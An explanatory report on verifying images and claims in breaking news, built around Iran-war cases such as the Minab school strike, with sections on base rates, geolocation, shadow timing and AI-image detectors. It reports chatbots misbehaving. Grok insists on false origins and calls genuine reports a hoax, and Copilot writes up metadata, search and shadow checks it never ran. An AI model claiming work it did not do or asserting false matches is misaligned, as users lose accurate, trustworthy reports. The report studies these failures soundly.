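# Fast verification in breaking news: how it goes wrong, which practices hold up, and what AI tools change

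## What verification has to establish, and why the first hours are hard

Verification means establishing what a picture, video or claim does and does not show before relying on it. Reporters, fact-checkers, human rights researchers and officials all do it, and it is hardest in an information crisis, the period after a sudden event such as an attack, an earthquake or the start of a war, when demand for facts far exceeds the supply of checked ones. Much of what the public sees in those hours comes from phones and social media accounts. Much of the checking is open-source investigation (OSINT), which uses material anyone can obtain, such as posts, satellite images and the public tracking of ships and aircraft. People usually ask whether a picture is real, and that question has several parts, as a post from the summer of 2026 illustrates.

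On 8 July 2026 the United States launched airstrikes on Iran, and President Donald Trump posted a picture of a fire on Truth Social as "retribution" for Iranian attacks on ships the day before. He had taken it from Open Source Intel, an X account that had captioned it "Chabahar, Iran". Payne (2026), in *Image Trump Posted as 'Retribution' Against Iran*, traced the scene to the Shahran oil depot in Tehran, which Israel had bombed on 15 June 2025. Open Source Intel deleted its post and said Iranian accounts had been circulating the picture with the wrong date. The photograph showed a real Israeli strike, but the caption wrongly linked it to the American strikes, an error that no test of the file for signs of forgery could have found.

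### The questions inside "is it real?"

A checker has to answer five questions, each on its own evidence:

- Is the file an unaltered record of something that happened?
- Where and when did someone record it?
- Who is in it?
- Who or what caused the event in it?
- Does it support the claim that people attach to it?

Authenticity, strictly speaking, is only about whether an image has been altered, and settling that doesn't settle whether the event it shows took place. In March 2026 a sharp picture of a downed American pilot in Kuwait circulated widely, and some news outlets published it. The man appeared to have four fingers on each hand. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP, whose findings Digital Journal carried, detected SynthID in the file, an invisible watermark that identifies images made with Google's AI tools. Yet the event seems to have been genuine. A video showed the same scene,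 satellite imagery confirmed the location, and Kuwait was reported that day to have mistakenly shot down three US warplanes. AFP also found an earlier, blurry copy on Telegram that may have been the source of the AI version.

An AI picture can also illustrate an unconfirmed event. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) found that a picture of an old couple in their underwear beside masked rioters was AI-made. That finding did not make it any clearer whether rioters had robbed such a couple.

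Errors about place and date usually come from reused footage. One video shows two oil tankers, the Adalynn and the Front Eagle, after they collided near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2025. PolitiFact (2026) found that people sharing the clip had since falsely described it as showing a US tanker that Iran had struck, then a Liberian-flagged vessel, then the American attack on the Iranian ship Touska in April 2026.

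A single post can get several things wrong at once. Annie Lab's *Viral Tehran strike video shows old footage and misidentifies man in image* (2026) examines a post from 20 July, which drew nearly 4,300 likes and said that the US military had killed Ismail Masri, an official of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, in a major strike on Tehran. The video was genuine footage of an Israeli strike on posts of the Basij militia four months earlier. The man in the picture was an Iranian military adviser, and Masri was a Hamas commander who had died in Gaza.

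Establishing cause takes different evidence from establishing place and date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. A correctly placed and dated photograph of the ruins does not show who fired. Here, that inference depends on identifying the weapon and knowing who owns it. Trump blamed Iran. Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe (2026), in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school*, reported that journalists and researchers had found evidence of a Tomahawk missile hitting the area, and that the United States was the only country in the war that had Tomahawks.

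Even when all of this checks out, the claim may still be false. After the attack on Westminster Bridge in London in March 2017, an account called @SouthLoneStar posted a press photograph of a Muslim woman walking past an injured person and wrote that she was ignoring the victim. The photograph was genuine, and the place and date were correct. Guy, Vis and Faulkner point out in *Verifying and questioning images* that it was one of seven frames, and that others clearly showed her distress. The account turned out to belong to Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran covert influence campaigns. Dozens of British newspapers had reported on the tweet, mostly to condemn it, which brought it to a much larger audience.

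### Two ways to be wrong

Verification can fail through incorrect acceptance, which is believing something false or fake, or incorrect rejection, which is dismissing something true or genuine. Newsrooms tend to worry more about incorrect acceptance, with some reason. In *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, Baig and Kietzmann (2026) describe how AI-generated pictures of the Iran war fooled international outlets, including their employer, Deutsche Welle. Journalists who became suspicious of several images from the agency SalamPix searched their archives and found many more.

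Wrongly rejecting something true harms different people than wrongly accepting something false. Days after the Minab strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. It was authentic (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*). The same paper describes Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man in Gaza who was raising money for food online when accounts on Bluesky decided that he was an AI creation. Their evidence was garbled English embroidered on his blanket, which is common on mass-produced textiles. He spent hours trying to convince people he was real. In June 2025, after long experience of official lying, many Iranians distrusted Israeli warnings of strikes on civilian areas by default, even though wrongly dismissing a true warning could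 get them killed.

A newsroom that becomes more suspicious of everything will keep out more fakes, but it will also reject some genuine material. The law article *Deep Fakes* warned that news organisations might hold back from rapidly reporting real, disturbing events for fear that the evidence would turn out to be fake. Circulating a fake can also make it easier for people to dismiss real events. Iranian accounts used an AI-generated picture of a backpack to illustrate the Minab deaths, and its exposure helped people who wanted to deny the bombing. Mahsa Alimardani told PolitiFact that "the regime illustrated real deaths with fabricated imagery".

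When the public knows that convincing fakes exist, someone incriminated by a genuine recording can call it fake and have a better chance of being believed. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018) calls this benefit the "liar's dividend" and argues that it grows as efforts to educate people about fakes succeed.

Reuters reported in March 2026 that an initial internal military investigation had found US forces likely responsible for the Minab strike. The Pentagon had still not acknowledged that finding in June (Pamuk and Singh, 2026, *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*), and in July Trump dismissed the evidence of US responsibility as "AI" (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children*).

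Other denials are harder to check. In March 2026 Trump said that images of 250,000 Iranians at a rally for the new supreme leader were "totally AI generated" and that the event "never took place". Reuters' *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (2026) noted that Reuters and many other organisations had run photographs of crowds in Tehran, but that a brief search found no Western report with the figure of 250,000. The crowds were real but the number may have been wrong, so a checker has to check them separately.

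### Why the first hours are different

Most of these mistakes would be easy to avoid a week later. In the first hours there are few independent witnesses, and the people who speak first are often parties to the event. On the evening of 30 March 2026, Trump posted an uncaptioned night video of explosions and a mushroom cloud. An unnamed official told *The Wall Street Journal* that it showed US strikes on an ammunition depot in Isfahan. EBU Spotlight's *Bunker-buster bombs in Isfahan* concluded that nobody could verify the clip independently, since it contained little to identify the location. The official may well have been right, but an outlet that ran the video as confirmed was relying on that person's word.

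An official source may also publish something that is neither a record nor clearly a report. On 30 August 2026 Trump posted an AI-generated clip of explosions and wrote that Iran's oil hub, Kharg Island, was "being blown to smithereens". Stewart and Lawder, writing for Reuters, could not tell whether he was threatening an attack or announcing one, and several hours later there was still no evidence of an attack. Knowing that the clip was synthetic did not establish whether the United States was bombing Kharg.

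Old footage often circulates while new footage is scarce. In the first two weeks of the Iran war, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) identified at least 15 miscaptioned videos and eight AI-generated images. The sample is small and not random, but it suggests that checkers who first ask whether a clip is AI-made may be looking for the less common fault. Recycled footage also looks real because it is real. One of the pictures said to show the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln after an Iranian missile hit had been online since at least 2021, according to an Associated Press check that WTOP published. Iran's leadership said the ship had been struck and US Central Command said it had not, so both statements came from combatants.

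Search is also weakest in the first hours. A reverse image search looks for earlier copies of a picture. If it finds one from before the event, the caption is false. If it finds nothing, the picture may be new and genuine, new and fake, or old and missing from the index. Text searches are similarly limited, because the rumour may be the only thing anyone has yet written about the event.

Competition to publish first also makes verification harder. Open Source Intel attributed its Chabahar error to posting hundreds of times a day in real time. Established outlets make mistakes under this pressure too. In January 2019, a short video appeared to show teenagers from Covington Catholic High School taunting a Native American man, Nathan Phillips, at the Lincoln Memorial. One copy on Twitter drew 2.5 million views, and several articles were out within 24 hours. A much longer recording emerged days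 later and showed that another group had been goading everyone present. Guy and colleagues report that many news sites had to correct or retract their articles, and that some faced lawsuits.

Speed also multiplies copies of a claim, which look like confirmation. Chesney and Citron describe "information cascades", in which people stop attending to their own information and pass on what they assume others have reliably established. The Chabahar picture went from Iranian accounts to Open Source Intel to the president of the United States, so a reader who saw it in all three places had seen the same mistake three times. Evidence is independent when its errors do not share a common origin with the other evidence in use, and the number of accounts repeating a claim is a poor guide to how much independent evidence there is.

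### Base rates and the odds rule

How far should a given piece of evidence move a checker's opinion? Bayes' theorem gives the answer in a form simple enough to use on paper:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the new evidence. For a question such as "is this picture fake?", the natural starting point is the base rate, the share of such pictures that are fake. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are the odds that the claim is true after considering the evidence.

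Take an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that 5% of the pictures in circulation are fake, and that a test catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine pictures. The prior odds of a fake are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A flag is nine times as probable for a fake as for a genuine picture (90% against 10%), so the likelihood ratio is 9. The posterior odds are 9 to 19, which is a probability of 9/28, or about 32%. The same sum for 1,000 pictures:

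| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Genuine | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

About two-thirds of the flagged pictures are genuine, even though most people would call the test 90% accurate. A pass is more reliable here, since only 5 of the 860 unflagged pictures, or 0.6%, are fake. If half of the pictures had been fake, a flagged picture would have had a 90% chance of being fake. The error rates of real detectors vary a good deal with the kind of image.

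In practice, nobody knows the base rate during a crisis. Full Fact's count can't be used to work it out, because it includes only posts already found to be false or misleading. A checker can still try a low and a high guess and see whether the conclusion holds for both.

The rule applies to statements as well as software. If an official would call a picture fake whether or not it was, the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the odds. The same is true of an accusation from a belligerent who would have blamed the other side regardless.

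### The standard checklists

Newsrooms have had written guidance on verification for more than a decade. Poynter (2014) announced the first *Verification Handbook*, a free guide from the European Journalism Centre for journalists and aid workers in emergencies. The first advice in the excerpt that GIJN published as *A Guide to Verifying Digital Content in Emergencies* is to put a plan and procedures in place before a disaster happens. The European Journalism Centre's latest edition, *Verification Handbook for Disinformation and Media Manipulation*, edited by Craig Silverman, also covers bots, closed messaging groups and deepfakes. The most recent example in its chapter on images is from late 2019, so the chapter predates the AI picture tools now in common use.

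That chapter recommends five questions from First Draft, a project that trained journalists to check eyewitness media: is this the original version, who captured it, where, when and why? First Draft's *Verification Guide* (2015) grades the possible answers in traffic-light colours, because checkers can rarely be certain about every aspect of an eyewitness video. The questions work well for tracing a file, but they don't separately cover who appears in the picture or who caused the event. A checker with green answers to all five may forget that those questions remain open.

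Investigators of war crimes and human rights abuses have a more formal standard, the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, released an advance version in 2020, and the current text dates from 2022. Andrea Fortuna's *Berkeley Protocol* (2025) lists the protocol's six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. The protocol serves people whose material may end up in court, and PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) argues that reporters need one of their own.

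Reporters could immediately adopt the order of the phases, which puts preservation before verification because posts disappear. Open Source Intel had deleted its Chabahar post by the time Payne published, but an archived copy preserved the caption.

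## Tracing a picture or video to its source, place and date

After saving a copy, a checker tries to find out who published the picture first, where the camera was, when it was recording and whether anyone else filmed the same scene. Checkers call the search for the place geolocation and the search for the time chronolocation. They do both by comparing the picture with independent records, such as maps, satellite images and weather archives. The times in this table are rough and assume a practised checker and a picture with something recognisable in it.

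| Step | What a match proves | What a failure does not prove | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow reposts back to the earliest copy | The picture existed by that date, so any caption with a later date is false | That the picture is new, since older copies may sit in deleted posts or closed groups | Minutes to an hour |
| Contact the uploader or photographer | Little alone, but an original file and the neighbouring frames are strong evidence | That the uploader is lying, since people in danger or offline often can't answer | Minutes to days |
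| Run several reverse image searches | An identical frame leads to other captions, dates and credits | That the picture is fake, since no engine indexes everything | About ten minutes |
| Match landmarks to maps and satellite images | The picture depicts that place | That the scene is invented, since interiors and open country offer little to match | Half an hour to days |
| Fix the time from shadows, weather and clocks | The recording fits a certain window, if the place is right | That the caption's time is wrong, since cloud or a poor angle can hide the evidence | An hour or more |
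| Compare other footage of the scene | Several cameras recorded the same thing | That the event did not happen, since perhaps one person filmed it | Hours, or days if satellite images are slow to arrive |

Reporters and researchers worked through most of these steps in public after the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026. Chatbots gave wrong answers about some of the same pictures.

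### The school

In New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), Nilo Tabrizy, an investigative reporter who covers Iran, described tracing a video found on Telegram of a crowd outside a smoking, partly collapsed building. Because search engines match still images, Tabrizy took screenshots from several points in the video, ran them through Google, Bing and Yandex, and found no copy older than 28 February.

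That result was only weak evidence that the video was new. PolitiFact (2026) examined two other items from the same war, and searches found earlier copies of both. A photograph said to show Hezbollah and Lebanese troops capturing Israeli towns was a Reuters picture of a military exercise in May 2023. A video of a huge explosion showed a chemical warehouse blowing up in Tianjin, China, in 2015.

In Minab, it was nearly impossible to reach the person who filmed. Internet traffic in Iran fell by 98% on the day of the strike, and researchers at the campaign group Human Rights Watch could not safely speak to witnesses or families. Their report, *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026), relies on two people who had spoken to them. A source who saw nothing can still save time. Someone told Tabrizy that the school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base on Resalat Boulevard,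 which narrowed the search from a whole town to one road.

Tabrizy then spent about 30 minutes searching the boulevard in Google Earth and OpenStreetMap for a building with the same outline and the same large trees. By then someone on Telegram had also matched the trees, the building and the curb pattern to a satellite image, which let the reporter finish much faster. Two other researchers, Chris Osieck and Anno Nemo, arrived at the same coordinates.

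EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* describes how public broadcasters in the European Broadcasting Union's verification network pooled their findings to locate the school. Carlos Baraibar of the Catalan outlet 3Cat Info used satellite imagery to show that it was near two Revolutionary Guard buildings, identified by signs in Farsi. Eyewitness videos then confirmed the area.

Agreement between teams is stronger evidence when each team found the location separately. *Investigating Israeli Claims of an Iranian Missile Strike on Minab School* (2026), by the Arabic fact-checking site Misbar, places the school at 27.109879, 57.084718. Tabrizy's point is 27.109896, 57.084759, about five metres away, a difference to be expected when people click on the same roof separately. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) lists Tabrizy's point to all six decimal places, a precision of about ten centimetres,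 so it probably adopted an existing location and adds little independent support. Geolocation depends less on agreement between teams than most evidence does, because anyone can open the map and repeat the comparison.

Finding where an image was taken can also disprove a claim about it. Accounts that blamed a failed Iranian missile for the strike circulated a photograph of what they said was the launch. Misbar located it in Zanjan, in north-western Iran, at least 1,300 kilometres from Minab. The snow-capped mountains in the background should have been a warning, since Tabrizy noted that they wouldn't be visible from Minab. The photograph was therefore not evidence of who hit the school, and Tabrizy left that question open without weapon fragments or footage of the impact.

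Footage of a missile did appear later. Bellingcat, a Netherlands-based group of open-source investigators, was the first to work out where it was filmed. NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) confirmed that the location was a housing development under construction across the street. The sign at a clinic entrance and many other details matched the compound. NPR judged the clip authentic and noted that AI-generated videos of the war typically lacked details of a specific location unless the place was already well known.

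That argument was good in March but has since weakened. In August 2026 Google added a feature to Google Earth that laid AI-generated scenes over real satellite, aerial and 3D imagery, then withdrew it a day later. According to Fortune's *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (2026), users had almost immediately made images of fake military installations and disasters at real locations. Google said the images carried a watermark, but the episode shows how easily someone can now put an invented event in a real place. A checker who has matched every roof and road still needs evidence that the event happened there.

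Investigators cannot locate every genuine picture. Stanford Law School's *Annex A. Confirmation Details for Multimedia Used in Case Files* (2025) documents the checks on 83 videos and photographs, which covered place, date and time, any camera metadata, and reverse image searches. The researchers excluded from their report any file they could not geolocate. That rule is sound for a legal report, although it favours places with distinctive buildings over a bare room or a field. A newsroom can still use a file it cannot geolocate as a lead.

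### The time of the strike

Human Rights Watch narrowed the time of the missile strike to an 84-minute window. A satellite image shows the school intact at 10:23 a.m., and the first video of the attack appeared on social media at 11:47 a.m. Iranian officials put the strike at about 10:45, which falls within that window. The method only requires judging from the pictures whether the building is standing. Its weakness is that an upload time gives only the latest possible time of recording.

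Shadows can narrow such a window. A vertical object and its shadow give the sun's altitude *a*, because tan *a* is the object's height divided by the shadow's length. The altitude depends on the latitude φ, the sun's declination δ (its angle north or south of the equator, which changes with the date) and the hour angle H, which is 15° for every hour before or after solar noon:

sin *a* = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

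Minab lies at about 27.1°N. On 28 February the sun's declination is about −8°, and solar noon there falls at about 11:54 local time. At 10:23 the sun was therefore about 48.5° high, and a two-metre post cast a shadow of about 1.8 metres. By 11:47 the sun was at 55°, the shadow had shortened to about 1.4 metres, and its direction had swung about 32°, to almost due north. Near midday, direction is a better guide to the time than length, but a checker can use it only after working out which way the camera faced, which is one reason to find the place first.

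Shadows alone can't establish the date, because the same sun angles return to Minab in mid-October and again every year. Checkers also look at the weather, the state of buildings and trees, and local habits. Saturday is a school day in Iran, as the Flemish broadcaster VRT pointed out, though many people doubted that children would have been in class that day.

Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* used the sun's position to put several Minab videos in order. A clip from Telegram, filmed at about the same time as the earliest video in the sequence, showed the school already smouldering. A video showing a wave of attacks was probably filmed later, so the school appears to have been hit before that wave. To infer this, Bellingcat needed only the order of the clips, which is easier to establish than their exact times.

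If the "before" image in a satellite comparison is old, the damage it reveals may predate the event being reported. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, the European Union's Copernicus programme published a map that marked many buildings in a village near Mandalay as destroyed, and attributed the destruction to the quake. EBU Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* reports that Jenny Hauser, of the Eurovision Social Newswire, checked older imagery and concluded that much of the damage, though real, might date from 2023, when NASA had recorded major fires there.

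### The graves

Some people had dismissed the aerial photograph of freshly dug graves as AI-generated. *Mass burial of students in Iran* (2026), by the Indian fact-checking site Alt News, traced it to a post by Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi. Reuters had published it on 2 March, and so had several large Indian outlets. But Reuters credited the Iranian Foreign Media Department, so its publication of the photograph did not make the source any more independent of the Iranian government.

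Independent evidence came from commercial satellite images that Planet Labs took on 1 and 4 March of the Minab Hermud cemetery, about 3.5 kilometres from the school. In the first image, taken less than 24 hours after the attack, Human Rights Watch could see soil preparation in one plot. By 4 March, the upper half of that plot contained rows of individual graves.

Other pictures cover the days between. Aerial imagery published on 2 March shows at least 100 new grave positions, with machines digging 83 of them. A video from the state news agency IRNA shows digging, and photographs from the funerals on 3 March show crowds beside the graves. Much of this also came from Iranian state sources, but a forger would have had to make all of it match a foreign company's photographs of the cemetery. Alt News separately matched a picture from Iran's embassy in India to the cemetery on Google Maps.

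None of this establishes how many people the strike killed. State media had put the toll at 168, but IranWire, an outlet run by Iranian journalists abroad, asked why there seemed to be far fewer graves. Human Rights Watch could not confirm that all 100 graves were for victims of the school strike, and noted reports that at least two funerals took place elsewhere. Later counts were slightly lower. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) gives the UN mission's figure as at least 156, and Airwars has at least 157.

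On 3 March, an Indian lawyer and influencer who supports the governing party, the BJP, said the photograph showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. His post had more than 600,000 views by the time Alt News wrote about it. The next day he said the same of another picture of the cemetery. Google's chatbot Gemini and Grok, the chatbot built into X, reportedly made similar mistakes, identifying the photograph as disaster imagery from Turkey or Indonesia, according to the AI Incident Database's *Minab Hermud Cemetery*.

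A fake image also circulated, showing people leaning over body bags, supposedly parents burying children from the school. The British MP Zarah Sultana was among those who shared it. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics specialist at the University at Buffalo, told Full Fact that it was AI-generated and pointed to identical portraits on several of the shrouds. Full Fact also took the first step in the procedure, tracing the earliest copy it could find, and the account that posted it said it had "shared the AI-generated photo symbolically". An admission like that is better evidence than any oddity in the pixels.

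Real and fake pictures of the same event are easy to confuse because they share a subject and a caption, and often the same accounts post them. A statement that "the Minab burial photo" was fake would have been true of the image Sultana shared and false of Araghchi's. Someone who read only that statement couldn't tell which picture it meant, and a search by subject would bring up verdicts on both. Doubt can also spread to the event itself, as it did with the AI-generated backpack. One of IranWire's questions about the strike was why state news agencies had used AI-generated images on the first day. Full Fact avoided this confusion by saying that the strike had reportedly happened and that the state media's pictures of graves did not match the fake. A fact-check should show the exact file it judges and mention any other pictures that readers may confuse with it.

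### How a lookalike becomes the "original"

*Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026), written for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, collects Grok's answers about the school video, which show how such errors develop. Asked when and where the clip was filmed, Grok said it came from the Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, in December 2014. When someone asked for proof, it linked to an NBC report whose footage looked nothing like the clip. When told this, it replied that the crowds, smoke, debris and silver car "all match exactly". Within a day, Grok told other users that the video showed a bombing in Kabul in May 2021. It later correctly placed the video in Minab, with the same confidence it had shown in its wrong answers.

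Crowds, smoke and debris appear in almost any video of a bombed school, so they are about as probable in a clip from Peshawar as in one from Minab. In the odds rule, their likelihood ratio is close to 1. A curb pattern or a clinic sign is much less likely to match by chance. Two copies of one recording also match in incidental details, such as where each bystander is standing. Comparing the clip with the NBC footage side by side was enough to establish that they showed different events.

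Once a checker accepts an old lookalike as the source, the new post seems to confirm the mistake. The lookalike's earlier date makes it appear to be the original, and the new caption looks like a familiar kind of hoax because recycled footage is so common in wartime. Grok repeated the Kabul error for hours about a genuine image that the Spanish broadcaster RTVE had published, and called the media's reports a hoax. DW's *Fact check* (2026) rebutted the Peshawar version, which had itself gone viral.

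Chatbots can misplace a photograph partly because of how they search. A reverse image search engine such as TinEye turns a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and searches for matches. The chatbots that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested in 2025 mostly described the image in words and searched for that description. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that one OpenAI model mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one wrecked by shelling in Kharkiv, because both fitted the description of a partly collapsed kitchen ceiling. Grok identified a photograph of the Valencia floods as Venice, largely because a man in it wore a "Venice Beach" shirt.

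The Tow Center asked seven chatbots for the place, date and photographer of ten published photographs by professional photojournalists. Only 14 of 280 answers were right on all three. Every chatbot also misjudged at least one photograph as AI-generated, often on the grounds that no news organisation had published it. GPT-5 gave this reason for a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza. Failing to find a published copy would be poor evidence of AI generation even after a thorough search, and it is weakest in the first hours, when a genuine new picture has no earlier copies to find.

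A list of completed checks also doesn't prove that anyone did them. Microsoft's Copilot wrote a report on a photograph from the Myanmar earthquake, listing a metadata check, three reverse image searches and a calculation from shadows. It had done none of these, and it wrongly placed the photograph at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

### What AI models can do with an unfamiliar place

AI models are better at working out where an unknown photograph was taken than at searching for a known one. In June 2025 Bellingcat compared models with Google Lens, a visual search tool, on 25 of its staff's holiday pictures from every continent. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, although Lens beat most of the other models. Two months later Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* scored answers to 20 of the pictures from 0 (no attempt) to 10 (the exact neighbourhood, trail or landmark). Google's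 AI Mode came first, and GPT-5 was markedly worse than o4-mini-high. On a picture of the Dutch beach town of Noordwijk, most earlier models had found the right country but the wrong town, GPT-5's stronger versions chose France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk. Most of the 24 models made something up at some point.

*Where on Earth?* (2025) tested 13 models with web search on 810 images. For 500 of them, the models only had to choose the country from several options, and for the other 310 they had to give a street-level location. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average accuracy, 56%, and the best model with downloadable weights scored 35%. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) found that ten models did better in North America and Western Europe than in under-represented areas, and that success depended mainly on towns, street-level views and recognisable landmarks. Minab is a small town in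 a country that rarely appears in training data, and smoke and rubble may hide whatever landmarks it has, so averages from holiday pictures probably overstate how accurate the models would be for this kind of work.

The 2025 scores are out of date because newer models have replaced most of those tested. Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) report in *GeoRC* that by January 2026 the best commercial models rivalled expert human players at naming the location in GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street scene is. They also collected 800 explanations from champions of the game, covering 500 scenes and clues such as soil, architecture and the shape of licence plates. The models were still worse than the champions at explaining which evidence led to an answer, and many did this poorly even when they named the right location. Small open-weight models explained their answers little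 better than a program that was given the answer but not the picture and made up its reasons.

A reporter has to be able to repeat the match, so the explanation matters as much as the answer. A model's stated reasons may therefore be less useful than its guess, which a checker can test against a map. Estimating when an image was taken is a separate problem, but knowing the place helps there too. In tests on unfamiliar cameras, *TIGeR* (2026) reports that a system given the location along with the image made errors 2% to 25% smaller than one given the image alone.

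Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, told readers not to worry about AI taking investigators' jobs. In a comment that Willison (2025) quoted, he compared the change to swapping a hand whisk for an electric one: "either way you've got to check if your peaks are stiff". If a model had suggested a candidate town, Tabrizy might have started the half hour of work on Resalat Boulevard sooner, but someone would still have had to match the trees and the curb.

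## Testing whether a file was generated or altered by AI

When searches find no earlier copy of a picture and nobody can reach the person who took it, many people turn to an AI-image detector, a program that scores how likely an image is to be AI-generated or AI-edited. Several are free and return a score within seconds, much faster than matching trees and curbs to a satellite image.

A detector checks only whether a file is authentic, so it should not flag an old photograph with a new caption. Chopra (2026) reported in *What's real anymore?* that AFP had published more than 500 fact-checks on the Iran war by the start of April, and that only a fifth to a quarter of them involved AI.

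### How detectors work

Some detectors look for traces that the generation process leaves in the pixels. Many generators compose a picture in a compressed form, then expand it into pixels with a component called a decoder. The decoder leaves regular patterns too faint to see, for example in fine texture or in how neighbouring pixels relate to one another, and a detector can learn these patterns from examples.

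Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, isolated one such trace. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a picture, and a decoder, which restores it. A generated picture has already come out of a decoder, so compressing and restoring it once more hardly changes it, while a photograph changes more. Pandey scored the change as

*s*(*v*) = −log(1 − cos(φ(*v*), φ(*R*(*v*))))

*v* is the image, *R*(*v*) is the restored copy, and φ is the list of numbers a general vision model uses to represent a picture. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so the score rises as the copy gets closer to the original. Pandey set the cut-off to flag 5% of genuine photographs. The method caught 94% to 100% of the images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, when it used the exact decoder that had made them, but only 7% to 42% when it used near-identical versions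 of those decoders. A checker with a new picture rarely knows which generator to suspect, and companies often keep their decoders private.

Other detectors start from a large vision model trained for another purpose, such as matching pictures with captions. The developer leaves most of that model unchanged and trains a small classifier on top of it, using images labeled as genuine or generated. The classifier can then use general features of the picture, including its content, as well as pixel traces.

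Detectors of every kind do well on the generators in their training data and worse on others. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, blame narrow training sets, since developers mostly collect images that a generator produces with fixed prompts and default settings. They used a detector's own mistakes to steer a generator towards realistic pictures that the detector misclassified, and then trained the detector on those pictures. Average balanced accuracy rose by 14.6% for one detector and 6.5% for another. Balanced accuracy averages the share of AI images that a detector catches and the share of genuine images that it passes, so guessing scores 50%. The gain is useful, but detectors still need retraining as new generators appear.

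Multimodal language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, accept pictures as well as text, so a user can ask one whether a picture is real. Some developers also train such models specifically for forensic work. These models can use knowledge of the world to judge a picture. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, flagged it, and its explanation mentioned that the real sign had survived the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. OpenAI's GPT classified it as genuine because the light and terrain looked consistent with a real fire. World knowledge is least useful in the first hours of a new event, when the model's training data contain nothing about it.

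### What a score of 96.9% means

Most detectors calculate a number between 0 and 1, and their makers choose a threshold, usually 0.5, above which the program labels an image as AI. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. Websites often show the number as a percentage, but "96.9%" rarely means that there is a 96.9% chance that the picture is fake, though readers tend to take it that way.

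Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, compared several open detectors on 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them AI-generated. One version of a detector called AIDE scored a random AI face above a random genuine one 99.6% of the time. At a threshold of 0.5 it still missed about 10% of the AI faces, because its best threshold was about 0.32. Another version of AIDE worked best at about 0.06, and a different detector, Nonescape, worked best at 0.88. At 0.5, Nonescape flagged 396 of the 1,000 genuine faces as AI. A score of 0.7 would therefore be a strong sign of AI from one of these detectors but unremarkable for a genuine face from another.

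A detector's scores are calibrated if, for example, about 97% of the images that score 0.97 are AI-generated. Developers can correct scores that are not calibrated. Singh and colleagues did this for the version of AIDE that ranked the faces so well, cutting the average gap between its scores and the actual share of AI images from about 13 percentage points to under 1. But they needed labelled faces from the same collection, and the correction holds only for similar pictures in a similar mix of real and AI.

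Even a perfectly calibrated score depends on the share of AI-made pictures in the collection used to calibrate it. Suppose a developer calibrated a detector on a collection that was half AI-made and half genuine, and it gives a new picture a 96.9% probability of being AI-made. The odds are about 31 to 1, and since the collection was evenly split, the likelihood ratio is also 31. If only 10% of the pictures in a checker's queue are AI-made, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the posterior odds are 31 to 9, a probability of 78%. If 1% are AI-made, the probability is 24%.

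Software can also fail without warning. Singh and colleagues fed their system an image consisting of a single pixel. Four of the five detector scores were missing, and the fifth, 0.019, indicated a genuine image. The program that combined the scores treated the missing ones as evidence and returned a 99.85% probability of AI.

A newsroom can test a detector on genuine photographs instead of interpreting its raw score. Pandey ran each detector on a set of genuine photographs and set the threshold at the score that only 5%, or 1%, of them exceeded. A newsroom could do the same with phone pictures from its own archive, saved the way messaging apps save them. It would then know roughly how often the tool flags genuine pictures of the kind the newsroom handles.

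### Netanyahu's café video

On 12 March 2026 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, gave his first press briefing since the start of the war with Iran. People online claimed that a frame of the video showed six fingers on one of his hands, and that he was dead and had been replaced by an AI double. He had five fingers on each hand throughout the video. On 15 March he posted a video from the Sataf café in Jerusalem in which he joked about the rumours and held up both hands.

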